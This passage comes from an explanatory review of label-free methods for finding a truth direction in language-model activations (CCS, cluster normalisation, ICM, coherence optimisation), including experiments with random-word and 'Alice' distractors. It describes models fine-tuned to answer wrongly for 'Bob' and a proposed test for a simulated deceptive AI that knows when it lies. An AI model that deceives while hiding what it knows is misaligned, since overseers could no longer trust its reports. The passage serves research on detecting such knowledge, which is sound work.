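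Burns and colleagues set this bit by computing test-set accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure. Canavan and colleagues did the same with AUROC. One bit is much less information than hundreds of labels, but choosing it this way means the reported scores can't fall below 50%, an advantage the prompted answers didn't have.

The same problem arises in work on combining unreliable sources of labels. Suppose several sources each guess a hidden answer of 1 or −1, and their errors are independent. We can calculate the product of two sources' accuracies from how often they agree, using a scale where 0 means chance. A product of 0.3 could come from accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, or from −0.6 and −0.5. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) describes two ways to choose between these. We can use knowledge of whether a single source is better or worse than chance, or assume that the sources are better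 than chance on average. For a truth probe, the second approach could mean choosing the end of the direction that agrees more often with the model's own answers, but the assumption fails when those answers are mostly wrong.

Burns and colleagues proposed using logic instead. Suppose the probe puts two statements, A and B, in different groups. One must then be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The group in which the probe places "A and B" is therefore the false one. This works because "and", unlike negation, does not treat true and false symmetrically.

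They didn't test this proposal. It requires the model to evaluate compound statements and the probe to read the result along the same direction. Results from labelled probes are somewhat encouraging, since Bürger and colleagues' general direction also separated true from false compound statements. If every new question asked about an "and" statement, the right answer would always be "No", and centring would erase the signal by subtracting the averages. Mixing in an equal number of "or" statements would balance the answers.

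In practice, it would be simpler to use a few questions with known answers to identify which end of the direction means true. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote on 11 such questions would pick the correct end about 93% of the time. This works only if the true end stays the same for the questions without known answers, and readings sometimes reverse, as Lampinen and colleagues found for questions about the topic of a conversation. A search repeated in each new context would have to identify the true end each time.

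## Why a search without labels can find something other than truth

A search without labels can find the right direction but swap true and false, which a few known answers can correct. It can also find the wrong direction altogether. The CCS loss is low whenever a probe gives opposite, confident values to the two copies of each question. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement just as well as truth.

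### Two theorems about the loss

Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It could give a 1 when the right answer is "Yes", or when the question has an even number of letters. Now consider a probe whose output is h for the "Yes" copy and 1 − h for the "No" copy. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's averaged answer is

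[h + 1 − (1 − h)] / 2 = h.

A probe that counts letters can therefore have a perfect loss. (The outputs of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, but they can come as close as one likes.)

One might still hope that truth does better among imperfect probes, which are the only ones that training produces. The second theorem rules this out. Start with any probe and choose any set of answers g. Wherever the probe disagrees with g, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, which reverses its answer. The consistency loss stays the same, because

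(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1),

and squaring removes the minus sign.

The proof requires a small change to the confidence loss. The 2022 version depends only on how close the smaller output is to 0, so changing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias, so they use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead. This minimum is 0.1 for both pairs of outputs. With this version, for any probe, every other set of answers has a probe with exactly the same loss.

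The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. A probe that counts letters needs access to the question, but a CCS probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express such a rule. They add that the probe CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, none of which guarantees that it will track truth.

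### How much linearity rules out

A classic result in geometry, Cover's theorem, gives the number of labellings that a linear probe can produce. Suppose n points lie in d dimensions in no special arrangement, and let C(n, d) be the number of ways to divide them with a flat boundary through the origin. Now add a point. Every existing division still works with the new point on one side or the other. Both sides are possible only if the boundary can pass through the new point without changing the division of the rest. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so this is possible for C(n, d − 1) of the divisions. Therefore

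C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1),

which leads to

C(n, d) = 2 × [the sum of (n − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1].

In two dimensions the formula gives 2n, so a line through the origin can produce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In general, a linear boundary can produce every labelling when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half when there are twice as many points as dimensions. The share then falls quickly. In 4,096 dimensions, it drops from one half for 8,192 points to less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ for 16,384.

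CCS scores a "Yes" copy and a "No" copy of each of n questions, which gives 2n activation vectors. Centring makes the "Yes" vectors add up to zero, and likewise the "No" vectors, so at most 2n − 2 of them are independent. If the activation space has at least that many dimensions and the vectors are otherwise in no special arrangement, a linear probe can produce any set of answers except all "Yes" or all "No", and scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as desired. For 600 questions and one prompt, 2n − 2 is 1,198, far below the space's 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can produce all but two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers.

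Using more questions would exclude most arbitrary labellings, including letter counting, unless the network happens to store the letter count as a direction. But it wouldn't exclude other features that the network stores as directions. The linear representation hypothesis, which gives us reason to expect a truth direction, also implies that there are many such features.

If many probes can reach a low loss, salience strongly influences which one training finds. To output 0.95 for one copy and 0.05 for the other, a probe needs projections of about 2.9 and −2.9. That takes a weight of about 2.9 on a feature whose coordinate is 1 or −1, but only about 1 on a feature whose coordinate is 3 or −3. Gradient descent starts from small weights, so it tends to reach the solution with the smaller weight sooner. This fits the bias towards directions of high variation that Schouten and Bloem traced to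 the confidence term.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by adding features to three of the 2022 datasets, which contained film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and short texts to classify by topic. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the 11-billion-parameter T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top principal component of the differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

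In the first experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end, and the rest had "Shed". Both copies of a question had the same word. With Chinchilla, the label-free methods classified film reviews well without the added words, but no better than chance with them. Instead, the principal component, k-means and many of the CCS runs separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and some of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy.

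The effect depended on the model and the task. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, the right answer remained more prominent than the added word, and the principal component and k-means still found the answer. The instruction-trained T5 was more resistant to the added words, although some CCS runs found them. With the original T5, every label-free method performed at chance on topics, while a probe trained with labels could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the information was present but not salient enough. However, they report the labelled probe's accuracy on its training data, and by Cover's count a probe can fit any labels perfectly if the dataset is small enough.

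The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt stated whether Alice thought it was positive or negative, again chosen at random. With Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment at every layer tested. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

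These probes may not represent Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same results if it detected whether the word in her opinion, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, chose the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. The final example ended with "Alice says" and a topic choice, which differed between the two copies of the prompt. In Chinchilla, nearly half the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while classifying most other texts correctly. The principal component and k-means mostly classified texts by their real topic, and the instruction-trained T5 was unaffected.

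This third result is less clearly a failure than the first two. The completed sentence is about what Alice says, so when the text is about a company, the sentence is true if it names the wrong topic. A probe that matches what Alice says may therefore be tracking the truth of the sentence it was given, while the experimenters scored it on the text's actual topic.

### Why the added word does not cancel

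The first result is puzzling because "Banana" appears in both copies of a question. Subtracting one copy from the other should remove the word, as it removes the topic in the three-coordinate example. The word can affect the difference only if the network stores something that depends on both the word and the answer.

We can add such a feature to the example as a fourth coordinate. It is 3 if the text contains "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. Centring leaves this coordinate unchanged because its average is zero over both the "Yes" copies and the "No" copies.

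| Question | Added word | Difference in truth | Difference in fourth coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | Banana | 2 | 6 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | Shed | −2 | −6 |
| Are cats mammals? | Shed | 2 | −6 |
| Are cats reptiles? | Banana | −2 | 6 |

The differences have a variance of 4 along the truth axis and 36 along the fourth, so the fourth axis is the top principal component. If we classify the questions by the sign of their difference along this axis, we separate "Banana" from "Shed" and get two of the four questions right. With a weight of 1, a CCS probe has a loss of 0.072 along the truth axis and 0.002 along the fourth, so keeping the run with the lowest loss would select the wrong probe. If the fourth coordinate were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the truth axis would be the top component again.

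Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method also selects the fourth axis, which has an eigenvalue of −72 compared with −8 for truth. Dividing by the variance along each axis would only produce a tie, because the two copies have exactly opposite values on both axes. Two prominent eigenvalues would at least be a warning sign, as they were for COPA.

### Why a network might store such combinations

The fourth coordinate is an exclusive or (XOR), a function of two yes-or-no facts that is true when exactly one of them holds. If we write each fact as 1 or −1, their product carries the same information. Truth in a contrast pair also has this form, since it depends on whether the answer given matches the right one. We can easily see why a network would compare an answer with the right answer or with Alice's opinion, but there is no obvious reason for it to compare the answer with "Banana".

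*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites experiments by Samuel Marks as evidence that networks store such combinations anyway. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and gave them to LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, even for statements the probes weren't trained on. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each word, but they could no longer detect the combination more accurately than checking whether at least one of the words was present, which gives the right result 75% of the time. The model must therefore have learned something in training that makes the combination readable.

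The finding may not hold everywhere. In a preliminary test on another model, probes detected a name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy each, but detected their combination with at most 75%.

Storing the product of two facts could be useful to a network. Any function of two facts a and b, each written as 1 or −1, is a weighted sum of a, b, ab and a constant. If a network also stores ab along its own direction, later layers can read any such function linearly. A network might compute many combinations early on because any of them could be useful later.

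Alternatively, the combinations could be a side effect. Suppose the components that compute a are slightly affected by b, so that the network adds a·v₊ to the activation when b is 1 and a·v₋ when b is −1. We can write both cases as

a·(v₊ + v₋)/2 + ab·(v₊ − v₋)/2.

Even a small difference between v₊ and v₋ gives the product its own direction, though a faint one. In Marks's experiments, the name and the word "not" each appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, while their combination appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards.

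If combinations were usually as strong as the features they combine, labelled probes would also fail more often than they do. A probe trained only on statements marked "Alice:" couldn't distinguish truth from the product of truth and speaker, so it would give both equal weight. On statements marked "Bob:", the two would cancel and the probe would fail. But a probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, so the product must have been much weaker than truth.

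Centring and subtracting the activations of contrast pairs removes features that depend only on the question or only on the answer. The features that remain depend on how the two combine, and truth is only one of these. A faint distractor that would hardly affect an ordinary probe can therefore become the largest remaining difference.

### Centring within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before the search. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the activations of the two copies of each question and clusters the averages. Truth has opposite values in the two copies, so it cancels in the average and should not affect the clusters, while the added word is the same in both and remains. The method then centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster.

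In the four-coordinate example, suppose the clusters match the added words. Both "Yes" copies with "Banana" have a fourth coordinate of 3, so subtracting their average leaves zero. Their truth coordinates are 1 and −1, which average zero, so subtracting the average doesn't change them. The same happens in the other groups, so the copies then differ only in truth.

The main tests used Mistral-7B, an openly available model, and film reviews modified as in the first two experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, but with a variety of random words.

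| Added text | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement for random words also appeared in five other models, though its size varied. Laurito and colleagues applied ordinary centring to the test questions, so the probes had to work on activations that still contained the distractor.

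They generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues did. With Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion lowered the accuracy of CCS almost to chance, yet only a few probes seemed to follow her opinion. They could not reproduce the effect of the implied opinion on any of the three models they tried, and CCS remained accurate with either kind of centring. Chinchilla was much larger than any model they used, but nobody has established whether size explains the difference.

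Cluster normalisation requires "Yes" and "No" to be the right answer about equally often in every cluster. Alice's opinion met this condition because the experimenters chose it at random. A real expert is usually right, so most reviews the expert calls positive would be positive. Centring that cluster would remove much of the truth signal, as centring does in any unbalanced dataset. The method also can't remove an opinion that combines truth with another feature, such as that of the anti-capitalist Alice, who is right except about companies. In the cluster of company texts, her answers are the exact reverse of the truth, so the same direction fits both.

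A prompt without a distractor can also affect the search. Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's results on *TruthfulQA* improved when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues tested similar instructions on another set of true and false claims, many of which were meant to mislead. The instructions raised the accuracy of the top principal component in Mistral-7B from 66% to 79%, and cluster normalisation made no difference. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without the instructions, so they seem to have made truth more salient without making more information about it available.

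### Distractors that nobody inserted

"Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to occur in real data, so these experiments don't show how often natural features cause the same problem. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested features closer to those in ordinary text, using Llama 3.1 8B before any post-training. They took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and, in separate experiments, altered randomly chosen ones by adding punctuation, changing the tense, or including a character who agreed with the solution. Label-free methods generally did worst when the added feature was most salient.

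They then used texts that already contained competing features. One dataset had political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, whether the prompt asked about leaning or accuracy. They also sorted online comments by toxicity when the prompt asked about another feature, such as sexual explicitness.

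Canavan and colleagues found the same problem beyond searches through activations, in methods that prompt the model repeatedly with its own earlier answers and in probes trained with labels on easier tasks. Combining several predictors, or combining label-free training with labels from easy tasks, helped only sometimes. The poor result on political facts may be partly because a model with eight billion parameters probably lacks the information needed to tell whether many of these statements are true, while their political leaning is often obvious from the wording.

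*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) tested how well labelled and label-free probes could judge which of two answers was better, at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Both kinds of probe worked better in the second half of the network, but the label-free probes' performance changed abruptly between layers. This would happen if a label-free probe starts to work only at the layer where the wanted feature becomes the largest difference within the pairs, while a labelled probe can use the feature in earlier layers.

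In an extreme case, the wanted feature isn't salient at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test in which the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, though the prompt only asked which of two poems was better. The paper's method, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing. The test was designed to be impossible, because nothing in the prompt or the model's training links a poem's quality to the sun.

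### How many truth-like features there are

Burns had hoped that few other features would follow the same logical rules as truth. A model would be unlikely, for example, to represent what Bill Gates would say is true unless the text was about him. A researcher could search repeatedly for features unrelated to those already found, then choose among the candidates. Burns guessed that choosing would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

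Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as superstitions. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so stricter logical tests would not exclude them. Farquhar's experiments don't settle the disagreement, because Alice appeared in every prompt where a probe followed her opinion, and Burns's argument allows for a model representing the opinion of someone in the prompt. But real documents often mention what someone thinks, so a model may often represent particular people's opinions.

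There could also be far more truth-like directions than people with opinions. Suppose a network stores each of d facts on its own coordinate, with 1 for the true statement and −1 for its negation. Each of the 2ᵈ directions made up of 1s and −1s then gives every statement and its negation opposite readings of equal strength. With three facts, for example, (1, 1, 1) represents truth, while (1, 1, −1) represents the beliefs of someone who is wrong about the third fact. All eight directions have the same CCS loss.

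A network is unlikely to store every fact separately, since probes trained on number comparisons could also classify Spanish translations. A more realistic version has k groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, each with its own direction, which gives 2ᵏ truth-like combinations. Ying and colleagues found domain-specific directions, which suggest that k is greater than one, but also general directions, which make the combination for truth more salient than the others.

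One known answer from each group is enough to determine the sign of that group's direction, so choosing among the 2ᵏ combinations for k groups takes only about k answers. For ten groups, this is Burns's ten bits. But a researcher may not know what the groups are, and may have no known answers for some of them.

How simply the network represents truth may matter more than how many other features a search could find instead. If truth is a single strong direction, a labelled probe that favours simple solutions should find it as easily as a label-free search. If truth is hard to decode, neither method is likely to find it. On this view, a researcher should use whatever reliable labels exist and treat consistency as an additional check, or search by consistency and check the result against the labels.

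The distractor experiments support part of this argument. The model also represented the match between "Banana" and the answer as a simple direction, so simplicity alone doesn't identify truth. A few labelled reviews would have exposed the error, because the word was unrelated to their sentiment. But nobody could use labels to distinguish truth from a belief that agrees with it on every question the labellers can answer.

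## Whether the method could answer questions that people cannot

Burns wanted the label-free search mainly for questions that labellers can't answer. He imagined a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If such a model could predict next year's news well, it would hold information that no labeller has. A probe trained on labelled facts from past years might detect only what people believe.

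CCS works the same way whether or not anyone knows the answer to a question. Burns therefore thought that success on questions people can answer would be some evidence of success on questions they can't. This holds only if the model represents the truth of answers to both kinds of question in the same way.

### From correct answers to a truth signal

Burns defended that condition with two claims. He predicted that a model with the information to answer some very hard questions would answer new questions correctly if its prompt contained many such questions, each followed by the right answer.

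The second claim was that a model that does this will represent whether an input is true, because it needs the accuracy of a speaker's earlier answers to predict what that speaker will write next.

The claims rely on a training incentive that is much weaker beyond human knowledge, because almost no training text comes from a source that is reliably right about things nobody knows. If one text in 10,000 did, the saving in the simplified world would be about 0.0015 bits per statement, by the entropy formula. Burns answered that researchers could prompt the model, or adjust its training, so that it gives a noticeable probability to a truthful speaker who knows more than any person.

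Burns had two serious worries about this argument. The first was that a model might contain information without connecting it to sentences. MuZero, a program that plays board games better than people, must somehow represent whether a position is strong, but nothing links that representation to language. The second was that a language model might represent what a person would say more clearly than its own estimate of what is true, because representing what a person would say helps it predict nearly all human text.

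Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, accepted the first claim and, on a suitable reading of "represent", the second. But a model can represent something in a form that is hard to decode. Christiano thought the important comparison was between two ways of getting an answer out of the model, either reporting the truth or using all the model's knowledge to give whichever answer minimises the training loss. A search would tend to find the truth only if reporting it were simpler, and Burns had given little reason to think it was. Christiano still thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level.

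Poulis and colleagues found that the signal fades on harder tasks, as one would expect if models store harder knowledge less simply. The finding is only weak evidence for this, partly because they tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Using confidence to choose between candidates

Suppose the search finds two candidate directions, one for the model's own estimate and one for what a person would say. Burns proposed comparing them on questions too hard for people, where the human direction should give probabilities near 0.5 and the other should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

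The CCS loss already favours confident answers, because its confidence term penalises probabilities near 0.5. A search run on hard questions alone would favour the model's estimate over an honest "I don't know", but it would equally favour any other feature that gives confident readings.

The proposal also assumes that people can tell when they don't know something. In the thought experiment about the vault, someone who watches the video sees a diamond and is sure it is there. A model that simulates this person would answer with the same confidence, so the comparison would fail in the case that motivated the work. Popular misconceptions cause the same problem, since people who hold them rarely doubt them.

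A method can also give confident scores to claims that have no agreed truth value. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give the solutions confident scores and the political claims scores near the middle. The researchers measured the share of the variance in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of about 50% would mean that the method was equally confident about both. On Llama 3.1 70B, every label-free method and every method trained on easier tasks stayed below 60%, although some ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The mixture was artificial, and some methods only learned to tell mathematics from politics, but a confident score was still poor evidence that the model had an answer.

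Burns sketched another test for a model that also represents what a deceptive AI would say. To lie deliberately, the simulated deceiver has to keep track of when it is lying. The activations behind its answers should therefore be better than those behind the honest answers at predicting where the two sets of answers disagree. The test depends on a guess about how a network would simulate a liar.

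One reply to Burns suggested checking a proposed plan against all the candidate features instead of choosing between them. The check would reject the plan if any consistent and prominent feature put it on the opposite side from plans known to be good. This requires only that truth be among the features considered. However, the check would also reject a good plan that a simulated person wrongly thinks is bad. With many truth-like features, it might reject almost every plan unless it ignored the less prominent features.

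### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment on reading knowledge that a model doesn't express. The researchers made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight openly available models on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked which hemisphere a city is in, Bob uses its longitude instead of its latitude.

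Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. They called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. Alice's easy questions represent cases where people can check the answers, and Bob's hard questions represent cases where people can trust neither their own judgement nor the model's output.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same there. On Bob's prompts, where they differ, probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the training distribution.

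They measured the result as a share of a gap:

share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained to give correct answers on Alice's. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about three quarters of the gap. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, the best recovered 89% of the gap.

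| Probe | Trained on | Labels | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | Alice, easy | Yes | 75% |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | Alice, easy | Yes | 72% |
| Difference of means, single prompts | Alice, easy | Yes | 69% |
| Logistic regression, single prompts | Alice, easy | Yes | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, single prompts | Alice, easy | Yes | 60% |
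| CCS | Alice, easy | For the sign only | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy | For the sign only | 54% |
| Top principal component | All questions | For the sign only | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | For the sign only | 15% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the label-free search. Its supposed advantage is that it can train directly on questions nobody can label, but doing so made it much worse here. The information was available, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. Mixing the prompts probably introduced other prominent contrasts, such as whether an answer fits Bob's rule. Probes trained to give Bob's answers also didn't follow the model's output when Mallen and colleagues applied them to Alice's prompts, which suggests that the activations contain both sets of answers whoever is speaking.

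CCS and the principal component rarely switched to following the model's output, and their scores on Alice's easy questions were a good guide to their scores on Bob's hard ones. That would help a researcher who can measure scores only on the easy questions. Labelled probes usually scored better, but their scores on the hard questions were less predictable.

The label-free methods also depended heavily on wording. In Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when every question had the same format, and none of it when the formats varied. Ending each of the varied prompts with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised this to 52%. Poulis and colleagues likewise found better transfer when prompts included a request for a judgement.

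Probes might show when to distrust the model even where they can't supply the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new prompt departed from that pattern. With the best probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob.

These results are good evidence that a truth signal can remain when a model's output is wrong, but weaker evidence about questions beyond human knowledge. People knew all the answers, and the fine-tuning taught the models to answer correctly for Alice, apparently on hard questions as well as easy ones. People could not provide that training for questions they cannot answer.

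The share recovered rose with the model's capability. Canavan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 in the 8B version. In the larger model, labels from this very easy task worked better than any label-free method when at least 99% of the training commands were safe.

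### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, doesn't look for a direction at all. Burns was among the researchers who developed it. ICM searches for a set of labels such that a pretrained model, shown all the labels but one, can predict the missing one. The score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

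The sum measures mutual predictability, and α, usually between 20 and 50, sets its weight. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, for example that two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right. Without these rules, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

For example, the claims to be labelled might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the reverse of each. The rules allow only one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them favour honest behaviour in one pair and dishonest behaviour in the other, so the labels in one pair don't help to predict those in the other. Of the remaining two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that marks the claims for honesty and correct code as "True".

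That last step also determines which side is true. Reversing all the answers changes the ICM score, unlike the CCS loss, because the labels are ordinary words that the model already associates with some claims more than others.

Trying every labelling is impossible for a large dataset, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
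3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The search therefore accepts some bad steps early on, which lets it escape a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on *TruthfulQA* dropped only moderately. The experimenters then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new examples.

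| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a *TruthfulQA* question true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels were correct answers, except in the third row, where each came from a single human annotator. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two orientations, so they overstate its accuracy. ICM fine-tuned the model, whereas CCS trained a linear probe on unchanged activations, so the comparison reflects that difference as well as the two ways of searching without labels.

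Of these, the task about blog posts comes closest to a question that people can't answer, because it is the one on which the annotators did much worse than the model. Prompting the model with their labels didn't bring out its full ability. It is still a modest case, because the model had to recognise patterns of style, and the bloggers themselves had supplied the information needed to check its answers.

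The *TruthfulQA* result is more relevant to the difference between truth and popular belief, because it shows that a label-free method can favour correct answers over popular ones. However, informed people wrote the correct answers, so a model could succeed by predicting what an informed person would say.

Logical consistency contributed less than mutual predictability. Without the consistency rules, results on *TruthfulQA* were only moderately worse, but on the chatbot replies the search nearly always gave every example the same label. The ICM labels worked better than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, apparently because their errors fitted the model's own concept of the task. That helps when the concept is right, but errors that follow from a wrong concept would be hard to notice.

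The method also worked at a larger scale. The experimenters used ICM labels to train a model that scores replies, then used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model, as its failure on the poems about the sun showed. This limitation matters most for questions beyond human knowledge. If "what experts believe" is more salient than "what is true", labels based on expert opinion will predict one another at least as well as true labels do, and rules against contradictions won't exclude them.

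Later work suggests that ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets. One simpler method repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels. Canavan and colleagues, who used this method in their own tests, report that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less computation to produce.

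Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, using three datasets and four models, and it did better than both pretrained models and chatbots. But when people's moral judgements are the standard, a high score means agreement with people, so the test can't show whether ICM found anything beyond human opinion.

### Why coherent answers might be accurate

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

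χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

ICM's score is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more probable (0.35) than mayonnaise (0.3), and for fries alone, ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so choosing the answers jointly gives a different result from choosing them one at a time.

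The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers with a code based on the model's probabilities. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. The most coherent answers are therefore those with the shortest description. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way in statistics to regularise a flexible method, so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data.

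Qiu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Suppose N questions, drawn at random from the whole set, have known answers. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on the known questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)].

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.15 for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe and 0.71 for one that takes 500 bits, which is almost no guarantee. Coherence helps only when the answers follow a pattern that the model finds very predictable.

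The assumption that the questions with known answers are a random sample fails when some questions are too hard for people to answer, because people can label only the easy ones. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a set of answers that is right on every easy question and follows human opinion on the hard ones.

According to a second theorem, the worst-case guarantee is best when the probabilities come from the model closest to the distribution that generated the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available, but caution that the method with the best guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice. The theorem also doesn't fully support using a pretrained model, because such a model approximates what people write, including their mistakes. A widespread and consistent mistake could be more coherent than the truth. In Krestnikov's experiments,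 models generally didn't favour correct answers over errors that followed a consistent rule.

ICM uses no known answers, so the first bound doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone can be enough, because the pretrained model has already learned from many examples in its training text. They give a heuristic argument but no proof. If they are right, the method still relies on human supervision, which comes from the training text.

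Experiments by Qiu and colleagues give the theory some support. They had a one-billion-parameter model answer 100 school mathematics problems, then repeatedly revise each answer in light of the others. After 40 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. Taking the best round of each run would give 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, some searches settled on answers that were coherent but poor, so they mixed in samples from the model's original predictions.

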